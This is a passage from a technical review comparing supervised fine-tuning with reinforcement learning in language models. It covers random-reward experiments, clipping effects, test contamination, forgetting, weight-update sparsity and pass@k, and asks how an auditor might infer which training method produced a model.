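where clip replaces any ratio outside the limits by the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. A positive score stops pushing the probability up once ρ passes 1.2. A negative score stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 0.8.

If the scores are random, with positive and negative ones equally likely, the upward and downward pushes cancel between the limits. Only the downward push remains above 1.2, and only the upward push remains below 0.8, so on average clipping moves a token that has drifted back towards its old probability. Wu and colleagues show why random rewards can therefore strengthen choices the model was already nearly certain of. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never acts but the upward push still can. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits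 are 0.4 and 0.6, and both pushes can act.

Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off or by making only one update per batch, which keeps ρ at 1 and so prevents clipping. The standard run gained about 21 points, while the runs without clipping showed no robust improvement over 650 steps. Some of those runs drifted upwards by chance, depending on the random seed. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping.

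Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, the RL methods RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, as the theory predicts, while GRPO and the older method PPO could raise or lower it considerably. They also found that in a simple choice problem unrelated to language, GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, drifted towards options that were likely at the start.

But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result when they removed clipping. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part clipping changed. They conclude that clipping makes the model more certain of its answers but gives it no useful signal to learn from.

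The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares only the typical sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so it averages out over hundreds of steps and can be outweighed by a smaller part that always pushes the same way. The conflicting runs are harder to dismiss, but both groups report large differences between runs, so one run with clipping and one without aren't enough to settle the question.

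Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Their measure of damage is the credit that correct answers should have received and didn't. If n of the G answers to a question are correct, the expected damage is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, n(G − n)/G is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are. But this is also the total credit that correct answers would get from an accurate reward. Random rewards remove all of that credit on average in both cases, so the stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. This may explain why training was steadier for stronger models, but not why they improved.

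### Memorised problems or useful habits

If random rewards amplify what a model already tends to do, in Qwen they may have amplified useful habits such as code reasoning, which Shao and colleagues emphasise, or memory of the test, which Wu and colleagues suspect the model had seen. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen's accuracy on the unfinished problems fell to 2%.

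To repeat the reward experiment on problems that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. The answers often had many decimal places, which would have made exact successes rare, so they used a graded reward. For a model's answer a and the true value b, it is

1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

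These results make contamination a serious explanation for the MATH-500 scores. *Spurious Rewards* also contains some evidence that fits this explanation. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points. But the arithmetic task differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It has no words to interpret, its reward was graded, and the model's token predictions were less confident at the start. Random rewards might therefore fail there even if the model had memorised nothing on MATH-500.

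Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because they also found gains in a Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. However, they also say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't rule out contamination either. Better evidence comes from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test but gained much less in their runs, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

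Both explanations can be right, since clipping may strengthen a memorised answer as easily as a good method. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes a broader condition that would cover both memory and skill, namely whether the model could already solve the task given several attempts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which would include questions the model had learned to solve.

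Part of the apparent gain from RL may come from the prompt format. According to Wu and colleagues, the official chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question, sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only brings Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it scored without the template. Shao and colleagues report that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, on these grounds and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with ordinary prompting. An ablation of the reward should therefore start from the best prompt for the untrained model, or the experimenter may mistake a change of format for learning.

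### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones into two training methods, each using half of the signal. One method only raised the probability of the model's correct answers, and the other only lowered the probability of its wrong ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and PPO.

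They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Comparing pass@k at different values of k separates a model's accuracy on a single attempt from the variety of its attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.6%.

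Training only on wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k at every k up to 256, and its pass@1 was close to what GRPO and PPO achieved. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1, but above k = 8 the model did worse than before training. The contrast was larger in Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training only on wrong answers brought its pass@1 on the MATH test set to 94.0%, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9% and the 94.5% that the model scores with the mode switched on. Training only on correct answers brought no improvement.

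A model can learn from feedback that only marks wrong answers because it already assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Suppose it gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the first, which is wrong. Under the rule that Zhu and colleagues derive, the raw score (logit) of a sampled wrong token with probability π falls by π(1 − π), and the logit of every other token rises by π times that token's own probability. With a step size of 1, the changes are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. Converting the logits back to probabilities gives 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. The second token gains more than the third because the model already gave it a higher probability, though the feedback favoured neither.

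The penalty rules out only one token, but the model already ranks the others from pretraining. If its second choice were also usually wrong, penalties would improve it much more slowly. Training also slows on its own, since a model that makes fewer mistakes receives fewer updates.

But both models belong to the Qwen family, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when Shao and colleagues gave it random rewards, so it might improve under many kinds of disturbance. A run that penalised randomly chosen answers would show how much of the gain depends on the penalised answers being wrong. The same experiment on Llama or OLMo models would help show whether the result extends beyond Qwen.

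*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random mistakes, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. It also cites evidence that training directly on reasoning with wrong conclusions can improve performance in other domains. Training on negative examples is therefore not unique to RL, so an auditor can't infer a reward signal from signs that a model learned from mistakes.

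### Which ingredient reduces forgetting

After training on a new task, a model often does worse on things it could do before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this forgetting in SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, which removes one of the five ingredients from the comparison. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best combinations of new and old skills. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost much less of their earlier ability than the SFT models.

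To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Penalises wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the model's own fresh answers | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Learns from a fixed outside dataset | SimPO, a method that contrasts correct and wrong answers | SFT |

GRPO behaved like the version of REINFORCE that ignored wrong answers, and SimPO behaved like SFT. GRPO and SimPO both use penalties, so they should have behaved alike if penalties protected old skills. The source of the answers mattered much more than the penalties, contrary to Lai and colleagues (2025), who attribute the protection to negative examples.

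This result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties mattered a great deal, because the two findings concern different outcomes. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is essentially Zhu and colleagues' correct-answer method. Leaving out the wrong answers made little difference to what a model forgot but a large difference to the variety of its answers. An ablation can therefore identify which ingredient caused one outcome, but the same ingredient may not have caused another.

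Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect of training on the model's own answers to how far the training moves the policy. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. For one image, the reference model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "9" a probability of 0.2. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers yields "4" and "8" in a ratio of 5 to 3. A policy with those proportions is always correct, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.22, the smallest possible for such a policy. SFT on labels that always say "8" also produces a policy that is always correct, but its divergence is 1.20. The SFT loss does not favour the closer policy unless the labels happen to match what the model would have said.

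They trained a small network on this digit task and measured how much it forgot about recognising pictures of clothes. The KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting closely for both SFT and RL (R² = 0.96). The usual RL penalty uses the reverse direction. The fit was looser for the language models (R² = 0.71).

Two further runs separated the effect of the divergence from that of the training method. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the small network on the perfectly accurate labels that would change it least. This model forgot less than the RL model. In the second, they ran SFT on answers from an RL-trained model, and the resulting model matched the RL model's balance of learning and forgetting. A model that has forgotten little may therefore have learned from an error signal with well-chosen targets.

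The second run also helps separate two differences between the rows of the four-way comparison: who wrote the answers, and whether new answers replaced old ones during training. The RL model's answers were a fixed dataset, yet SFT on them caused no more forgetting than RL did. This suggests that the content of the answers matters more than whether they are replaced during training. SFT on a fixed set of the starting model's own correct answers would test this more directly.

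Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients reach the accurate policy closest to the starting policy. Practical training evidently departs from this ideal. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models trained only on correct answers concentrated on those that appeared early and neglected other correct ones, whereas the closest accurate policy would have kept all the correct answers in their original proportions.

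### The dispute over generalisation

The best-known claim about the two methods is the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). The researchers trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another, using an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints and a street navigation task called V-IRL. For example, the jack, queen and king might all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model could adapt only if it had learned to read the rules instead of memorising that a king is worth 10. The RL models coped with new rules and new visual conditions, while the SFT models mostly kept applying what they had practised.

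However, the RL models had been through SFT first. The paper reports that this stage was necessary because without it the model's output format was too unstable for RL to work. The comparison was between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, so it shows what RL added to SFT but not what RL would do by itself.

Soon afterwards, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reported that SFT gave stable improvements that carried over between benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) explains how both results could be correct. It argues that generalisation depends on the optimisation, the data and the ability of the starting model, and isn't a fixed property of the SFT loss.

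The length of training is part of the optimisation. The same paper describes an earlier study in which a small amount of SFT on long worked solutions made models' answers longer and less accurate. With more data the models recovered, especially the larger ones. A researcher who stopped before this recovery would conclude that SFT damages reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* keeps the dataset the same size and tracks the model throughout training, to separate the effect of training length from that of the amount of data.

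*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, and narrows the generalization gap between RL and SFT by filtering the SFT data. GRPO also filters its data to some extent, since it learns nothing from questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. So SFT on all the questions and GRPO on the same questions learn from different sets.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) quantifies the role of data in a simplified model trained for a single step. If each prompt has K possible answers, each standing for a method of solving the problem, RL's shortfall from a perfect score on new prompts shrinks at least as fast as 1/K³. SFT has the same guarantee if the new prompts need only methods that the demonstrations use with a probability of at least 1/log K, which is about a third for 20 methods. The theorem doesn't prove that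 SFT fails on rarer methods, so it may still generalise to them.

The proof assumes that RL produces a balanced mixture of methods, which real runs may not do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO and PPO both reduced the variety of answers and often did worse than the untrained model at k = 256. Good generalisation is therefore weak evidence that a reward shaped a policy, because SFT on varied demonstrations could also produce it, and RL might not if the model started with only one method.

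### From one run to another model

An ablation shows what the signal contributed for one starting model, one algorithm, one set of prompts and one test. Even within that setting, comparing scores can mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.7 points more from correct rewards than from random ones. Shao and colleagues found that under spurious rewards the model wrote more and more code. Under correct rewards it also wrote more code at first, then less as it became better at reasoning in words. The two runs reached similar scores in partly different ways, so the correct reward may have shaped more of the final policy than the 7.7-point difference suggests.

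Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If correct feedback and the bias from clipping can each bring out a useful habit alone, the habit still appears when only one is removed, so each seems unnecessary. To detect this, the experimenter has to remove each one separately and both together, and repeat every version with several random seeds.

Results transfer poorly between models because the same signal acts on models that already behave differently. More Python helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and hurt Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right about twice as often without it. The format and incorrect rewards had made this model worse, but they improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points when Shao and colleagues also required rewarded answers to contain no Python. An auditor who knows that random rewards improved one model can't predict from this alone whether they would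 improve another, or in which direction they would change its behaviour.

The auditor also cannot run the missing ablation on the finished model. Shao and colleagues found that models which had already been through RL improved very little under nearly any reward, including correct ones. A flat result would therefore be better evidence that the model had little left to learn than evidence about the original signal. The auditor needs the starting model and enough detail about the training procedure to repeat it. A run with random rewards is then a useful control, and the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends it for RL research in general. If that run reproduces the behaviour in question, the behaviour is not evidence that the original reward favoured it.

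## Traces in weights and output distributions

An auditor who can't repeat the training can still compare the finished model with its reference model. If they have both sets of weights, they can subtract one from the other to see what the training changed. If they can only send prompts, they can compare how widely the two models' answers vary. Researchers have found large average differences between SFT and RL in both kinds of evidence. But many of these differences also depend on the learning rate, the number format or the training data, so they are unreliable for classifying a single model.

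### Counting the weights that changed

Let W₀ be one of the reference model's weight matrices, W₁ the same matrix after training, and ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The simplest statistic is update sparsity, the share of weights that training left unchanged. If training changes 200 of 1,000 weights, the update sparsity is 80%.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released copies of models from before and after a training stage to measure how many weights stayed the same. It counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, and RL left 68.5% to 96.0%. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of RL and no SFT, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

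In this comparison, "RL" includes DPO and several related methods that learn from judgements of existing answers, and these methods produced the highest figures. The models that learned from scores on their own answers kept 68.5% to 86.0%. The figures also depend on the tolerance. With a much stricter one, the figure fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for a model trained with the preference method KTO, and from 80.8% to 52.5% for one trained with PPO.

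In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful measure that counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is the same. Three SFT stages left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and 12 RL stages left 36.3% to 91.7%. A cut-off at 30% would classify all 15 stages correctly.

The same cut-off fails on models from more controlled experiments. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, which are an error signal. The table compares some of these models with some from Mukherjee and colleagues. The two groups used different tolerances, so only the large differences are meaningful.

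| Training | Signal | Weights unchanged | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside answers | Error | 7% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Error | 91% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | In between | 7–8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | In between | 81% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Distillation, learning rate 0.00001 | Error | 85–90% | Piskorz and colleagues |
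| Distillation, learning rate 0.00005 | Error | 52–60% | Piskorz and colleagues |

Mukherjee and colleagues think updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text it was already likely to produce, which requires little change. They also tested the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with both and 68.8% unchanged without them, so neither explains much of the sparsity.

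Piskorz and colleagues' results count against the idea that updates are sparse because the training text is familiar. At the same learning rate, students trained on the teacher's text had updates at least as sparse as those of students trained on their own text. The teachers came from the same model family as the students, so their text may have been somewhat familiar. Still, all these students learned from an error signal, so the 30% cut-off would wrongly label them as RL models.

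### Rounding and the learning rate

The learning rate has such a large effect because computers store weights with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studies GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL. At that rate, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the 0.02 weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change its stored value. In the paper's runs, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

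Sparse weight changes therefore don't mean that RL trains only a small part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues proposed something close to this after they froze every weight that had not changed in the first training run, retrained the models, and got almost identical results. Rounding would also produce this outcome, because the updates to the frozen weights would have been too small to change their stored values.

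Two interventions support the rounding explanation. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL. Shenfeld and colleagues, whom Miahi and Belilovsky cite, found that it also disappears when all of training uses 32-bit numbers. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that updates can change every weight in a 32-bit copy.

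The reward may still contribute to sparse updates indirectly, through the learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, and developers usually choose lower rates for RL than for SFT. Piskorz and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.00001 for GRPO when preparing their own teachers. Sparse updates are therefore some evidence of RL when an auditor knows nothing else about the training, but they can't distinguish RL from SFT with a low learning rate.

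Longer training usually changes more weights. In one of the RL runs that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, sparsity (the share of weights left unchanged) declined and then levelled off near 80%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found a decline during PPO. Zhu and colleagues compared models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reference model and measured sparsity of 53.8% after RL on mathematics and 36.3% to 38.4% after much longer runs on mixed tasks. An auditor who doesn't know how long training lasted could mistake a short SFT run for RL.

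Which weights change depends heavily on the reference model. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that shared a starting point but had different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding probably contributes to the overlap, since small weights need smaller changes to alter their stored values.

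Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained network also steers RL. They rotated the weights of selected layers without changing what the model computed, then ran RL again. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. But the rotation also changed which weights were small, so rounding could still explain the result.

### Singular values and directions

A matrix can change its effect on inputs in ways that counting weights would miss. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

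W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches horizontal inputs by 3 and leaves vertical ones the same length. Replacing the 3 with 3.3 changes one singular value but no directions. Rotating the outputs by 10° changes the output directions and leaves both singular values the same.

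If σ₀ and σ₁ are the lists of singular values before and after training, their relative change is |σ₁ − σ₀|/|σ₀|. In the example it is 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. To measure rotation, researchers usually compare the k directions with the largest singular values before training, the columns of U₀, with those after training, the columns of U₁. The cosines of the principal angles between the two sets' spans are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₁. If all the angles are 0°, the two sets span the same space. An angle of 90° means that the span after training contains a direction perpendicular to the entire span before training.

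Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changed the singular values and rotated the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The difference held when SFT and RL started separately from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. But models trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, showed the same pattern as RL. Since the standard versions of these methods learn from existing pairs of answers, the pattern can arise without rewarding the model's own attempts.

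In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, a draft from August 2025, Jin, Lv and colleagues found almost no difference between the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on the weights they examined. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the card game GeneralPoints, first with SFT and then with PPO, an RL algorithm. The singular values of the attention matrices changed by no more than about 0.005 in either stage. The principal angles began at 25° to 30° and rose towards 90°, with nearly identical curves for SFT and RL.

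The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement, since Jin and colleagues ran SFT at 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate Piskorz and colleagues used for SFT. Zhu and colleagues also measured rotation only in the strongest directions, whereas Jin and colleagues included all of them, even weak ones that a small update can easily rotate. Principal angles are sorted by size, so a rising curve doesn't show that the weakest directions moved most.

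Jin and colleagues tested whether the directions matter by swapping them between models. When they gave Llama's RL version the directions of its SFT version, its accuracy under changed card rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but the same swap in Qwen lowered accuracy only from 19.8% to 19.0%. They conclude that RL mainly repairs the damage done by earlier SFT. *GRRR* (2026) finds that the changes from SFT and later RL are almost at right angles or only weakly opposed, though they should point in opposite directions if RL repaired the damage by reversing SFT's rotations. The changes were more alike when SFT and RL started separately from the same model.

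Much of the spectral contrast may also come from the size of the updates. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the update ΔW, and a similar bound limits how far the strongest directions can rotate. A small update therefore leaves both nearly unchanged, whatever signal produced it. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the average size of ΔW was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT.

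*ISO* (2026) begins to separate the size of an update from its direction. It compares SFT and RL models that share the base model Qwen2.5-14B, and measures how much of each update changes singular values, relative to a random update. The share was close to the random level for RL and two to three orders of magnitude higher for SFT. This suggests that the updates differ in direction as well as size. But the SFT model learned from a teacher's answers, and the two runs also had different data and optimisation settings, so the form of the feedback may not be the cause.

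The singular values of ΔW may also offer a clue. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank, meaning that almost all singular values of ΔW were non-zero. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes one large singular value followed by a long, nearly straight decline. The two findings are compatible because even very small singular values count toward rank. To use this pattern as evidence of RL, an auditor would need to know how often SFT at similar learning rates also produces it.

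### The spread of answers

Output distributions require less access than weights, because an auditor can estimate them by asking the same question many times. SFT pushes a model towards giving answers in the same proportions as the data, while RL without a KL penalty pushes it towards always giving the highest-scoring answer. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the answers are. If 60% of the demonstrations for a question give answer A, 30% give B and 10% give C, an SFT model that matches them has an entropy of 0.90, using natural logs. An RL model that always gives A has an entropy of 0.

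A KL penalty makes the difference smaller. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference model has an entropy of 1.03, while the best policy has an entropy of 0.76 with β = 1 and almost 0 with β = 0.1. If all three answers earned the same reward, the best policy would keep the original entropy at any positive β. RL therefore does not always produce low entropy, because the result depends on the reward and the strength of the penalty. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared models before and after GRPO and observed no entropy collapse.

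SFT can also make a model's outputs less varied than its training data would suggest. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained by SFT on essay feedback written by people. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the model's comments and 27% of the human ones. The model also used fewer distinct words than people did and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. An auditor who saw only this repetition might wrongly suspect RL.

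Training targets can be narrower than the distribution they came from. Language models usually have a temperature setting that controls how much their answers vary. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. Piskorz and colleagues applied this setting to the teacher's token probabilities, so their students learned a sharpened distribution from an error signal. A low temperature during an audit can also make any model's answers look less varied.

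The form of the loss also matters. Let T be the teacher's distribution and S the student's. Forward KL is Σ T log(T/S), which penalises the student for assigning low probability to answers that the teacher gives. Reverse KL is Σ S log(S/T), which penalises the student for giving answers that the teacher rarely gives. Suppose the teacher gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, but the student can learn only one of two distributions.

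| Student's distribution over A, B and C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 98%, 1% and 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even spread, while reverse KL favours concentrating on A, even with the same teacher. A model can therefore learn to concentrate on one good answer without receiving a reward.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is a related clue. Suppose a set of symptoms means flu in 70% of patients and a cold in the other 30%. SFT on the true diagnoses favours a model that outputs "flu" with probability 0.7, which is calibrated. If each correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1, that model averages 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while one that always outputs "flu" averages 0.70. RL therefore favours the second model, which assigns "flu" a probability of 1 even though that answer is right only 70% of the time.

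Overconfidence doesn't prove that a model was trained with a reward, because SFT that repeats a small dataset many times can also make a model too sure of the answers it has seen. A reward can also encourage calibration if it scores the model's stated confidence. For example, suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have flu, and the reward for stating a probability q of flu is −(q − o)², where o is 1 if the patient has flu and 0 otherwise. Stating 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.21, while stating 1 gives −0.30.

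The overall distance between the output distributions of the starting and trained models is no more reliable as a guide. The earlier work on forgetting showed that training on a model's own answers tends to keep the KL divergence small. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that moved further from its starting model than an SFT model did.

### Success within many attempts

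Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RL gives models new abilities. In mathematics, they compared RL models with the pretrained models they were trained from, including Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about 9% ahead with k = 128 attempts.

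An invented example shows how pass@k curves can cross. On a set of ten problems, the reference model solves each of nine problems with probability 0.3 per attempt and never solves the tenth. After RL, the model solves each of six with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other four. The pass@k scores are 0.9(1 − 0.7ᵏ) before RL and 0.6(1 − 0.1ᵏ) after.

| Attempts (k) | Reference model | RL model |
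|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 89.7% | 60.0% |

RL doubled the model's single-attempt accuracy but left it unable to solve three problems that the reference model could solve.

A model given many attempts at a problem may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model had at least one for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the starting model's wider coverage, at least on this test.

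Yue and colleagues also found that distillation could expand the range of problems a model solved, because the teacher supplied new ways of reasoning. Higher pass@k at every k might therefore suggest training on outside targets, while pass@k curves that cross might suggest RL. One exception is the RL run described earlier, which only penalised wrong answers and raised pass@k at every k tested. Within distillation, Piskorz and colleagues found larger gains in pass@k with forward KL than with reverse KL.

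The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their RL runs were too short. ProRL, one of the long runs in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its developers at Nvidia report that it solved some problems that the starting model failed however many times they sampled it. If this result generalizes, crossing curves may be a sign of short or narrow RL, not of RL in general.

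The dispute is hard to settle because a finite number of attempts can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 12% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. If it succeeds once in a million, it will almost always fail all 1,024 attempts. RL that made this rare solution common would then appear to have created a new ability.

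### From a group difference to a test

No published classifier appears to predict from a model's weights whether it was trained with SFT or RL. It is less certain whether anyone has built one that works from text alone. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) examines whether SFT or DPO removes the features that distinguish machine-written text from human text, not whether text reveals which training method was used.

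Related work suggests that a classifier for weights is feasible. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reviews evidence from large collections of trained networks that simple weight statistics can predict a network's performance and training settings. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) presents TRACE, which checks a model's weights for signs that it was trained to comply with harmful requests. TRACE works on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and needs neither the training data nor any queries, but its developers tested it only on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Watch the Weights* (2025), the strongest directions of ΔW correlate with behaviours that fine-tuning added. These last two methods detect what a model learned, not which kind of signal trained it.

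A clear difference between groups doesn't guarantee a useful test. Suppose SFT models have an average entropy of 1.0 and RL models 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. With 100 models per group, the gap would be nearly five standard errors, which is strong evidence that the averages differ. But an auditor who classified models using a cutoff of 0.9 would misclassify about 37% of them, assuming both groups are normally distributed.

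Unequal group sizes can also make a poor classifier look good. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, lists 130 public models trained by SFT and 30 trained by RL from human feedback or other alignment methods. A classifier that always answered "SFT" would be right for 81% of them. A fair evaluation would report the error rate for each training method separately.

It would also need to hold out entire model families for testing, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise Qwen or Llama. The training set should include SFT at low learning rates, RL at the highest rates that remain stable, and SFT on the model's own correct answers. These cases would help keep the classifier from relying on the learning rate or how familiar the data was to the model.

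Variation between runs also limits which training effects can be detected. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* compares the effect of training with the differences between repeated runs. It detected a consistent effect of SFT on internal activity but none for GRPO. Failing to find the SFT effect in an unknown model would be only weak evidence of RL, because a short SFT run at a low learning rate might also leave an effect too small to detect.

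## Internal features and dynamics of models trained both ways

Researchers also compare the internal activity of matched models, because neither a count of changed weights nor the spread of answers shows how that activity differs. This is easiest in small recurrent networks, where they can calculate where the activity is heading. In a large language model, they first have to work out which part of one model's activity corresponds to which part of the other's.

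### Where the activity settles

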